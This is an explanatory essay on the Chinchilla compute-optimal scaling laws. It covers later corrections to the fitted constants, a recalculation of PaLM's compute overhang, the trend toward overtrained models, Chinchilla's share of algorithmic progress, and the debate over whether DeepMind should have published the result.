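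Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its full value. In the 2020 experiment it took about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. At small compute budgets, the best run would have ended before warmup did. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to finish warmup, which inflated the optimal number of tokens at those budgets. That number then rose only slowly with compute, so most of the added compute appeared to belong in larger models. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

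The last correction was to the settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens for every model, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting separately for each model size. With these changes, the best ratio stayed between 11 and 22 tokens per parameter at every budget they tested.

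Learning-rate decay, DeepMind's explanation, had little effect on the exponent. Porian and colleagues lowered it only from 0.60 to 0.57 by matching the decay to each run, and then reached 0.50 to 0.52 with a constant learning rate. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49 when they trained each model several times with matched schedules, a small change in the opposite direction from the one DeepMind had predicted. Decay is still worthwhile in practice, since Porian and colleagues found that it substantially lowers the loss, including in larger models.

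The two groups disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to the missing embeddings, but in Porian and colleagues' table the last layer accounts for less than half of the fall. They differ partly because Pearce and Song set out to explain the corrected figure of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected one. The errors affect small models most, and developers had extrapolated from those models to ones with hundreds of billions of parameters.

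### Tests of DeepMind's own methods

Miscounting had badly misled Kaplan and colleagues, so DeepMind's counts were worth checking too. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the sizes of 50 models from the widths and numbers of layers listed in DeepMind's paper. The standard formula's results differed from the reported sizes for every model, by 7.4 per cent on average and by up to 15.2 per cent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues then repeated Epoch's refit with the reported sizes, the recalculated sizes and a third set from a formula that matched 44 of the 50 reported sizes. With all three sets, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter and fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

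Schaeffer and colleagues also altered the model sizes to see how large an error the result could tolerate. Multiplying every size by the same number changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters but leaves it constant across budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model distorts the result more, because it changes small models by a larger proportion than big ones. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at Epoch's value of 0.366, the exponent for model size would range from 0.65 to 0.43 correspondingly. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count is roughly an error of this kind, which helps explain why it skewed the 2020 result so much. An error that stretches or compresses the whole range of sizes also makes the best ratio change with budget, while random errors mainly make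 it less certain.

These tests show that moderate mistakes in DeepMind's parameter counts would not have produced the rule of equal growth. But they reuse the runs Epoch recovered, so they can't show whether the same ratio holds for other models or other text.

A different weakness affects the parabolas that DeepMind used to find the best model size at each of nine fixed budgets. This method has since become popular, and its users include Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that it gives slightly wrong answers even when the data contain no noise.

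Unless α and β are equal, fitting a parabola misplaces the minimum, because a parabola is symmetric and the real curve is steeper on one side. If the tested models cover the same range around the best size at every budget, every recommended size is off by the same factor, but the estimated growth rate is still correct. With DeepMind's constants, the error is 0.3 per cent when the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1 per cent when they range from a sixteenth to 16 times it. Tests that are not centred on the best size introduce further errors.

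Czech and colleagues applied this to Llama 3, whose largest version Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 66 times Gopher's budget. They read the results of Meta's small test runs off a figure and fit parabolas to them, which reproduced Meta's published exponent of 0.537 for tokens. They then fit the full loss formula to the same data. Judged by that fit, the parabolas overestimated the optimal number of tokens for Llama 3's budget by about 60 per cent, and therefore underestimated the optimal model size by nearly 40 per cent.

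The estimated cost of this error is modest, because loss changes little near the best size. A better split could have reached the same loss with 6.5 per cent less compute, saving about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour (90 per cent interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million). Most of the waste came from the design of the test runs, since off-centre sampling accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the budget in Czech and colleagues' simulation. When they removed budgets with off-centre tests or nearly flat curves, the two methods gave almost the same answer.

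The methods' results differed more on DeepMind's recovered runs. The estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget was 37.9 per cent before this filtering and 12.5 per cent after. In each case, though, the waste is measured against another fitted formula. Czech and colleagues did not train the alternative Llama 3 or Chinchilla to see whether it would have been better.

### What depends on the exact constants

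Several sets of experiments now support the growth rates. Porian and colleagues' corrected exponents for parameters are 0.50 and 0.52, Epoch's refit gives 0.51, and Meta's figure for tokens implies 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* also cites Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 models, which found roughly equal growth. With a hundred times the compute, the optimal model is 8 to 11 times larger under exponents of 0.46 to 0.52, and 29 times larger under the 2020 exponent of 0.73, so the remaining disagreement is small compared with the original error.

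The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less general than the finding that parameters and tokens should grow roughly in proportion. DeepSeek also found that they should, but that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower when the text is better. The choice of runs can also affect the ratio. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and refit several sets of training runs. For large budgets, the fitted optimal ratio was below 18 when they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. When they started the fitting algorithm from DeepMind's published constants, they got nearly the same constants back, but a wider search found others that fit better.

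The predicted loss is the least reliable part of the result, because very different constants can fit the same experiments but give different predictions outside their range. For a model with unlimited parameters trained on 10 billion tokens, DeepMind's constants and Epoch's both give a loss of about 2.28. At 10 trillion tokens, DeepMind's give 1.77 and Epoch's give 1.85. Epoch's B is five times larger than DeepMind's, but its larger β cancels the difference over the range that DeepMind tested.

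Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how wide this range of possibilities is. They took four sets of training runs, including the one Epoch recovered from DeepMind's figure, and searched for constants that fit at least as well as those found by DeepMind's procedure. They kept the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter and extended the predictions to 300 times the largest training budget. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data.

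Some of that spread comes from imperfect fitting, which better algorithms could reduce. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 per cent of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75. These are the extremes the data allow, and Mlodozeniec and Frei do not estimate how likely they are.

The form of the formula is also open to question. *Skaling* (2026) tests a version that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a further power, as Kaplan and colleagues' formula had done. On one large set of runs, this cut the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds, but the error for the most distant predictions fell only slightly. The extra power changes the loss that the formula predicts, but not how the best split follows from α and β, because whatever minimises the sum of the two terms also minimises that sum raised to a positive power.

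Epoch's correction does not affect some AI safety arguments because they depend only on the growth rates. These include the claims that existing chips could have produced better models and that the need for text grows about as fast as model size.

The size of these effects depends on which constants are used. With DeepMind's unrounded values, a run with the best split between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's predicted loss using about a third of Gopher's compute, compared with about half using Epoch's values. Epoch's refit therefore makes the overhang smaller but doesn't eliminate it, and similarly reduces the estimated waste in PaLM, Google's largest language model of 2022.

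In their summary of *Chinchilla Scaling*, Epoch's researchers list earlier work that used the faulty constants. It includes a widely read blog post on running out of training text, whose estimate of the benefit of more text depends directly on B and β. At 300 billion tokens, the refit lowers the estimated loss due to limited data from 0.22 to 0.13. Developers who plan to serve a model to many users also need to estimate the benefit of more training, since a smaller model trained for longer than is compute-optimal costs less to run. They cannot work out how much extra training is worth paying for from the growth rates alone.

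Epoch had also used DeepMind's constants in its forecasting, to set an upper limit on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. Such forecasts depend on how quickly loss approaches its minimum as compute grows. Pearce and Song calculate that the loss above the minimum falls as C^−0.155 with DeepMind's constants and as C^−0.178 with Epoch's, where C is compute. Halving the loss above the minimum therefore takes about 88 times as much compute with DeepMind's constants and 49 times as much with Epoch's.

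## PaLM and the size of the capability overhang

Google announced its language model PaLM in April 2022, within weeks of DeepMind's paper. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. Training used 6,144 of Google's own chips for about two months. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than four times the compute used for Gopher. This makes PaLM a good case for measuring the overhang. If a smaller model trained on more text could have reached the same loss with less compute, the difference is compute that Google could have used to make the model more capable.

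### Nardo's estimate

The best-known version of this calculation is in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), a report on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Cleo Nardo wrote it during a six-hour paid work trial with Epoch AI. Using the loss formula with the rounded constants from DeepMind's paper, Nardo calculated a loss of 1.94 for PaLM. A model with 45.3 billion parameters, trained on 1.75 trillion tokens, would have the same predicted loss and need only 25.1 per cent of the compute. Nardo assumed that PaLM had cost about $12 million to train and concluded that Google had wasted $9 million. The training cost is uncertain, since the estimate Nardo cites, by the researcher Lennart Heim, ranges from $9 million to $23 million.

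Nardo's calculation is correct for the numbers that went into it. Above the formula's fixed part of 1.69, those numbers give PaLM a size term of 0.042 and a data term of 0.208, and give the smaller model terms of 0.097 and 0.153. Both pairs add up to 0.250. The smaller model doesn't quite use the least compute possible for that loss, because Nardo relied on DeepMind's reported growth rates, which don't exactly match the formula's rounded constants. On the same inputs, the minimum is a model of about 29 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, using 24 per cent of PaLM's compute.

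However, Nardo entered 585 billion tokens for PaLM's training data instead of the correct 780 billion. Nardo probably used a word count by mistake, since 585 is exactly three quarters of 780 and English text is commonly estimated at 0.75 words per token. The error makes PaLM's shortage of training data look larger than it was.

### The corrected estimate

Redoing the calculation takes three steps. The first is to find PaLM's loss above the fixed part, using the constants that Epoch's researchers give in *Chinchilla Scaling* after refitting the formula:

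482.0/(5.4 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 + 2085/(7.8 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 0.040 + 0.093 = 0.133

Reaching this total of 0.133 takes the least compute when α times the size term equals β times the data term. The size term should therefore make up β/(α+β) of the total, or 51 per cent, which gives 0.068 for the size term and 0.065 for the data term. PaLM's size term was 0.040 and its data term was 0.093, so Google had enlarged the model well past the point where using the compute for more text would have reduced the loss more.

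The last step is to work backwards from each term to the number of parameters or tokens that produces it:

N = (482.0/0.0683)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 116 billion

D = (2085/0.0649)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.1 trillion

Multiplying the two gives 2.4 × 10²³, compared with 4.2 × 10²³ for PaLM, so the smaller model needs 58 per cent of PaLM's compute. The table shows the same calculation with each set of constants.

| Constants | Tokens entered for PaLM | PaLM's predicted loss | Model with the same loss | Share of PaLM's compute |
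|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, rounded (Nardo) | 585 billion | 1.94 | 45 billion parameters, 1.75 trillion tokens | 25% |
| DeepMind's, rounded | 780 billion | 1.92 | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 28% |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 780 billion | 1.90 | 49 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 35% |
| Epoch's refit | 780 billion | 1.95 | 116 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | 58% |

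Most of the fall in the saving comes from the constants, and correcting the token count changes it only slightly. Even with Nardo's 585 billion tokens, Epoch's constants would give a saving of about half. The published formula puts PaLM's data term at 0.192, twice Epoch's value, so it greatly exaggerates how much the model would have gained from more text.

The estimate of two fifths is more trustworthy than the estimate of three quarters because it uses the corrected fit. It implies that Google wasted about $5 million if training PaLM cost $12 million, as Nardo assumed, or roughly $4 million to $10 million across Heim's range of prices. All of these figures rely on a formula fit to much smaller models trained on DeepMind's text, whereas Google trained PaLM on its own text and used a somewhat different design. Nobody has trained the 116-billion-parameter alternative to see whether it would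 match PaLM.

### A gain that comes only once

Nardo's first conclusion from the $9 million was that developers could improve language models immediately, without waiting for a new algorithm or a bigger budget. That is a fair description of an overhang, even with the smaller figure. The chips already existed, and developers only had to change the model's size and the amount of training data. A company with PaLM's hardware could have matched PaLM in a little over five weeks instead of two months.

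Google could also have spent PaLM's whole compute budget on a better model. By Epoch's constants, the best model for that budget would have about 154 billion parameters and be trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.938, compared with 1.950 for PaLM. With a loss 0.012 lower, the model would give the correct next token a probability about 1 per cent higher, as a geometric mean. By the same constants, the gap in predicted loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is 0.026, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. PaLM therefore probably had less unused capability than Gopher, because Google trained it on 2.6 times as much text.

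A developer can get this gain only once. After it adopts the best split between model size and training data, further progress has to come from more compute, better text or some other discovery. The gain also differs from the more familiar kind of overhang, in which unused chips pile up until someone writes the software for them. Google's chips were all in use already, and getting the extra capability required paying for another training run. Only developers who could already afford a run nearly as expensive as PaLM's could use the result to match PaLM.

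Developers also needed more text. A smaller model trained on the same 780 billion tokens could not have matched PaLM, because the data term would have stayed the same while the size term rose. But a developer could get most of the benefit without the full 2.1 trillion tokens. A model of 162 billion parameters trained on 1.56 trillion tokens, twice PaLM's text, reaches PaLM's predicted loss with 60 per cent of the compute, almost as little as the optimum requires.

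The overhang would have been much larger if Google had followed the 2020 rule exactly. In Nardo's version of that rule, a budget like PaLM's calls for about 1.5 trillion parameters and 275 billion tokens. A run that balanced parameters and data well could have matched such a model with less than a fifth of its compute. Google instead trained a model about a third of that size on nearly three times as much text.

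This was typical of the field. Nardo examined 45 language models from January 2018 to August 2022 for which a public dataset listed both parameters and training data. On the fitted trend, parameters tripled each year and data grew 2.3-fold. If developers had spent the same compute according to the 2020 rule, parameters would have grown about 4.1-fold a year and data 1.7-fold. Under DeepMind's formula, parameters would have grown 2.4-fold and data 2.8-fold. The actual growth rates fell between those of the two rules, which surprised Nardo because most researchers accepted the older one. Any estimate that assumes developers strictly followed the 2020 rule therefore overstates how much compute the correction freed.

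### Savings after training

A smaller model continues to save compute after training. The 116-billion-parameter alternative would need a little over a fifth as much compute to run as PaLM, so the chips that serve one copy of PaLM could serve between four and five copies of the smaller model. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that a developer spreads a model's energy consumption over all its later use, so a smaller model has benefits beyond its better performance.

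For a model with many users, this second gain is larger than the first. Training takes 6 × N × D operations and serving T tokens takes 2 × N × T, so the two are equal when T is three times D. PaLM would have reached that point after serving about 2.3 trillion tokens, and beyond it serving would have accounted for most of the model's total compute.

This changes which model is best. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the training bill alone. If a developer instead wants the lowest total for training and serving, the condition for the best split becomes:

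αA/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) × βB/D^β

With no users, T is zero and this is the original condition. As T grows, the bracket grows, so the developer should train a smaller model on more text, which makes the size term larger and the data term smaller. The table applies this to three models with PaLM's predicted loss, using Epoch's constants and assuming, for illustration, that each serves 10 trillion tokens. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOPs.

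| Model | Training tokens | Training | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 | 10.8 | 13.3 |
| Cheapest to train, 116 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Cheapest overall, 61 billion | 4.8 trillion | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The last model has nearly 80 training tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio. Training it takes 21 per cent more compute than training the compute-optimal model, but it uses 21 per cent less over its lifetime.

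Sardana and Frankle worked out a scaling rule of this kind in 2023. Epoch's researchers note in their summary of *Chinchilla Scaling* that the two had run no training experiments of their own and relied on DeepMind's faulty constants, which overstate the benefit of long training. At 10 trillion tokens, doubling the text lowers the predicted loss by 0.015 with DeepMind's unrounded values and by 0.008 with Epoch's. The advice to train longer still holds with Epoch's values, but the best amount of extra training is smaller.

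Developers have since gone much further past the optimum than in this example. Meta trained the smallest of its first Llama models, released in February 2023 with about 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or roughly 150 per parameter. A year later, it trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By Epoch's formula, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. The smaller model uses less compute for each token it serves, so it would make up the difference after about 11 trillion tokens. These figures are rough because Meta used different text and the formula comes from much shorter training runs. They also leave out the fact that an 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip, which matters to many users.

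*Agentic Large Language Models* calls such models deliberately overtrained, to distinguish them from undertrained ones such as GPT-3. Both kinds depart from 20 tokens per parameter, but an undertrained model wastes compute both in training and in use, while overtraining uses extra compute in training to reduce the compute needed later to run the model. A low loss relative to training compute is therefore no longer a good test of whether a developer has used its hardware well. Overtraining matters for safety because it makes a given level of capability available in smaller models. More people can run these models, and a company can run more copies of them on the same chips.

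### Chinchilla's share of algorithmic progress

The new split is one of many ways developers have learned to get the same loss from less compute. Researchers call the combined effect algorithmic progress. Comparing DeepMind's contribution with that total gives a better sense of its size than a dollar figure for one model.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used test results from about 230 models to estimate how fast the field improved between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, though their data do not directly show an improvement that large. Their statistical method cannot isolate individual innovations, so they calculated DeepMind's contribution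 separately from the old and new scaling laws. The new law reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

Since such gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. On that scale, a factor of two to four is 7 to 14 per cent of the factor of 22,000. The transformer gave a factor of about 7 (with an interval from 3 to 46) in the same study, or roughly 20 per cent. DeepMind's result was worth 8 to 17 months of average algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues published a month before Epoch's refit, so their estimate probably rests on the faulty constants. PaLM's corrected saving is a factor of 1.7, or less than seven months of progress.

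Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to build up the total from individual innovations. They switched off components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components were worth less than a factor of two. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

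| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to DeepMind's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |

DeepMind's correction comes out as the second largest single item, far behind the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the factor of 3.7 without training any models by the 2020 rule. They assumed that developers had followed that rule and that DeepMind's law is correct, and they acknowledge that the recipe behind many models is unknown. Nardo's 45 models suggest that the first assumption is too strong.

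The factor of 3.7 also depends on the choice of constants. Combining the 2020 formula for the best model size with DeepMind's rounded constants reproduces it at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Using Epoch's constants instead gives about 2.4, which lowers the share from 16 to about 11 per cent. A reasonable summary of both studies is that the new split was worth a factor of about two to a developer who had followed the old rule at that scale, and more to one with a larger budget.

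The gain from the correction depends on the compute budget, which is unusual among the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues examined. It is close to nothing at the small scales of the 2020 experiments and grows with the budget, though it stays below a factor of ten for most of the compute range in current use. Large developers gained more than small ones, largely because the old rule was less accurate at their scale.

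It also means that the measured gain depends on the point of comparison. DeepMind's rule would appear to deliver progress every year if compared with a series of ever larger models built by the 2020 rule, but it delivers none compared with the models developers have actually built since 2022. Gundlach and colleagues argue more generally that a trend in algorithmic progress measured from an old baseline can continue without giving today's developers anything new. A forecaster who extends such a trend could count the same one-time gain repeatedly.

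*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends the argument. In its simplest model, better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, so a sudden leap in algorithms would have to wait for more chips. The paper treats the finding of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which is too strong for an extrapolation from transformers with at most 29 million parameters. It also offers another explanation, that researchers developed methods suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. Neither account fits the Chinchilla correction very well. The correction needed no new chips, and its value grew with scale because the error it fixed in a formula had also grown.

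The overhang can also be expressed as months of growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, compute grows 1.7-fold in under five months, and 3.6-fold, the factor implied by DeepMind's published constants, in about eleven. For a developer in PaLM's position, the correction delivered the gains of a larger budget a few months early.

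The overhang was harder to find than to use. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an innovation whose value grows with scale can look minor, or even harmful, in small experiments. Other errors in how laboratories train their largest models could stay hidden for the same reason until someone pays for a large enough test.

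## DeepMind's decision to publish

In March 2022 DeepMind published a way to get a better language model from the same compute, which most of its competitors apparently did not know. Some people who worry about advanced AI regret the decision because they think the paper helped other companies build more capable models sooner. Developers adopted the finding quickly, but there is much less evidence that they would have taken long to find it themselves. Secrecy would probably have delayed them by between a few months and a little over a year.

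Hoffmann and colleagues do not explain why DeepMind published the result, but publishing was normal in the field. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a blog post about the laboratory's culture, describes papers in elite academic venues as the laboratory's core measure of success. Still, DeepMind could have held back the scaling result, as it did with Gopher, which it had trained by the end of 2020 but announced only a year later.

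### Who objected

Published criticism of the decision is sparse and brief. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review of how other fields handle research with harmful uses, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues write that the Chinchilla paper "may have increased the number of actors capable of developing powerful language models." The remark is half a sentence in a list of influential releases, and they offer no evidence for it. They are firmer about GPT-3, whose release they think likely sped up the spread of similar models. For future research, they suggest a case study of the effects of releasing the Chinchilla scaling laws.

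Nate Soares is blunter. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. His post *hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, written under the forum name So8res, mostly praises DeepMind for avoiding hype, but he adds in parentheses that he "was sad to see Chinchilla published". He also wanted DeepMind to stop all research on making AI more capable until people understood much better how to control it. His regret follows from that general view rather than from any estimate of what this paper changed.

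Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, goes further and argues that nearly all ideas about AI should be shared only privately among trusted safety researchers. That rule would have prevented the publication of almost all AI research, including DeepMind's paper, so it is no particular reason to single out Chinchilla.

### The argument for secrecy

A better argument against publication would be that developers could use the finding immediately. A developer that already had the chips and software for a large training run only had to choose a smaller model and collect more text. The engineering also became easier, since a smaller model doesn't have to be split across as many chips.

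The result was also cheap to check. DeepMind's direct comparison with the 2020 rule took two training runs of 10²¹ FLOPs each. At the price in Shafkat's example, both runs together would cost around $4,500, while training Chinchilla itself would cost about $1.3 million. A competitor that had read the paper could therefore test its central claim for about a third of one per cent of what DeepMind spent confirming it at full scale.

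A reliable scaling law also encourages investment, as Ganguli and colleagues had noted a month before DeepMind's paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls such laws strategically important for a similar reason in issue 317 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2023). A company has more reason to spend millions of dollars on a single training run if it knows it won't waste the money on the wrong model size.

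Wasil and colleagues point out that a laboratory can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. This favours waiting when the consequences are unclear. But the advantage of waiting shrinks as other people find the result or employees take it elsewhere.

Finally, a public paper reaches both careful and careless developers. Wasil and colleagues connect this to the unilateralist's curse: when many groups can each act alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Even if nine developers in ten were very careful, the remaining one might be the most likely to build and deploy a dangerous system. They also describe a race among 20 laboratories, all within three months of the leader, in which even careful developers feel pressure to cut corners. A published gain that saves a few months could bring a lagging laboratory back into such a race.

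The argument for secrecy assumes that the laboratory keeping the secret is more careful than its competitors. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable if the leaders are not responsible. DeepMind did not discuss what competitors might do with the method, which suggests that its researchers had not thought of it as something to keep secret.

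### How other developers used the result

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023, eleven months after DeepMind's paper. *LLaMA* (2023) cites Hoffmann and colleagues for the finding that the best model for a given compute budget is a smaller one trained on more data. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, was nearly a copy of Chinchilla's design. Meta reported that this model was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM.

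One of Meta's smaller LLaMA models, with 13 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's tests. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, using about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute. The Chinchilla formula does not account for this result, although it resembles what critics of publication feared. With Epoch's constants, the predicted loss is 2.05 for the LLaMA model and 2.01 for GPT-3, so on the same text the smaller model should have been slightly worse. The best split between parameters and tokens would have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 60 per cent of its compute. Meta did better than GPT-3 with about 25 per cent, and the further reduction presumably came from better text and other improvements in training.

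Prices support a similar conclusion. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Cutting compute to 60 per cent of its previous level accounts for roughly a fifth of a tenfold fall on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper hardware and better software would have brought the price down a long way without DeepMind's paper.

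Soon after adopting the rule, developers also began training models for longer than it recommends. Meta did this with its smaller LLaMA models to save on running costs, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists TinyLlama, Llama 2 and Llama 3 as further examples.

The scaling law was still useful to people who departed from it. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues used an adapted version to calculate that a developer expecting about a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. They also trained 47 models to test their version and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But when they fit the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios, it overestimated the benefit of extra text at very high ones.

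All of this is good evidence that developers read DeepMind's paper and changed their designs because of it. Whether the paper led them to build better models sooner depends on how long they would have kept their earlier designs without it.

### Would others have found it anyway?

Any developer could have found the error in the 2020 rule by comparing models of several sizes at a few fixed compute budgets, as DeepMind did. The error became easier to detect as budgets grew.

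OpenAI may have already suspected that very large models were a mistake. Before DeepMind's paper appeared, OpenAI had indicated that its next models would not be much larger than GPT-3, and at least one observer on a safety forum concluded that the company had noticed a flaw in its own scaling laws. This is weak evidence, because large models are expensive to run, which gives a company selling access to its models another reason to keep them small.

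PaLM is stronger evidence on the other side. Google made it far too large for the amount of text it was trained on, although Google and DeepMind had the same parent company. Google's researchers either did not know about the result or learned of it too late to change the design. Microsoft, Nvidia and AI21 Labs had made the same mistake, as had DeepMind itself with Gopher. The error lasted two years while these companies were training very large models, so it could plausibly have lasted another year or two.

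Meta and DeepSeek later confirmed in their own experiments that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates. But they already knew of DeepMind's result, so their work is little evidence of how soon they would have looked for this relationship unprompted.

If DeepMind had kept the result secret, employees who left would still have known it. Arthur Mensch, one of the paper's lead authors, left DeepMind and co-founded the French company Mistral AI in April 2023, about a year after publication. His two co-founders came from Meta, where they had worked on LLaMA. Former employees may be legally bound not to disclose confidential research, but anyone who had learned that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter would find it hard to design the next one as if it needed two.

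Wasil and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of keeping a secret with a hypothetical case in which each person who knows it has a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping it. They put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent if 100 people know, but that is the chance that nobody talks, and the chance of a leak is 39 per cent. Their figure of 92 per cent for 500 people is correct. DeepMind's paper had 22 authors, which on the same assumption gives about a 10 per cent chance of a leak. More people would have known, since every team training a large model at DeepMind needed the result.

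A rough limit on what secrecy could have achieved comes from assuming that no competitor would have found the rule for two years. By the corrected estimate for PaLM, a developer that kept designing models like PaLM would have trailed by about five months throughout that period. A developer that strictly followed the 2020 rule at PaLM's budget would have trailed by more than a year. Few developers followed it that strictly, so the lower figure is more realistic.

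### Wider access and gains at the frontier

Wasil and colleagues worry about the number of developers able to build powerful models. That number can rise without any improvement in the best model anyone can build, and vice versa. Pilz and colleagues model how more efficient training affects each. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, including for those who spend the most.

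They imagine three kinds of developer: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and groups with very little money, such as academic researchers. All three get the same efficiency improvements and keep spending the same amount. The large investors reach any new capability first. After further improvements, the companies with moderate budgets reach it too, and eventually so do the small groups. By then the large investors have moved on to something better, so they keep their lead.

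DeepMind's result fits this model imperfectly, because small groups gained almost nothing from it when they trained their own models. Most of the companies that benefited could already pay for a training run costing millions of dollars. For a company with a moderate budget, the saving on a model like PaLM equaled about six months of ordinary algorithmic progress. This supports the claim about the number of developers, but only for a short period and a limited group.

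Small groups probably gained much more from the finished models that larger companies released than from the scaling rule. Meta shared LLaMA's parameters with researchers, and they soon leaked onto the public internet, so people could use a model they could never have afforded to train. Pilz and colleagues note that such a release removes the barrier of training costs and is irreversible. DeepMind's paper contributed indirectly, because Meta's designs drew on it and smaller models are easier for other people to run, but Meta made the decision to share the parameters.

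Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers can widen their advantage by keeping efficiency gains to themselves. If DeepMind had kept the rule secret, it could have used it in every later model while others wasted compute. That would be welcome to people who trust DeepMind more than its competitors, but not to those who fear a concentration of power.

Under the same model, publishing an efficiency gain also shortens the time available to prepare for dangerous capabilities. In the shorter version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) expect most of these capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors, who can then warn others and help build defences before the capabilities spread. Publishing does less damage if those investors test their models thoroughly and report what they find, and more if a capability favours attackers so strongly that advance warning is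 of little use.

### What openness made possible

Outsiders were able to find and correct the mistake in DeepMind's fitted formula only because the paper included a plot of the training runs. If DeepMind had kept the result internal, the faulty formula might have continued to produce model sizes that were too small. Publication also allowed Sardana and colleagues to extend the law to cases that DeepMind had not studied.

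Forecasters and governments also needed to know that the old rule was wrong. Anyone who judged language models by their number of parameters would have ranked Megatron-Turing NLG far above Chinchilla, which has less than a seventh as many. A regulator who judged them this way might have watched the wrong models. The result also changed how much compute and text a forecaster should expect a future system to need.

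DeepMind would have struggled to give them this information without revealing the method. It could have announced that a new model scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU and left out the model's size and training data, but that would have shown faster progress without explaining it. Once DeepMind disclosed that a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens had beaten Gopher using the same compute, any competent rival could have worked out the rule.

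A more controversial defence is that using up the overhang in 2022 was safer than leaving it for later. The potential gain grew with every increase in compute, so if everyone had kept to the old rule for several more years, correcting it would have produced a larger jump in models that were already more capable. More people might have been working on safety by then, but they would have had less warning.

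This defence is weaker for Chinchilla than it appears, because developers were already departing from the 2020 rule. It also depends on what safety researchers would have done with the extra time. If they need capable models to study, they lose little when those models arrive slightly earlier. If they mainly need years to solve problems that do not require such models, any acceleration hurts their work, even if later progress partly offsets it.

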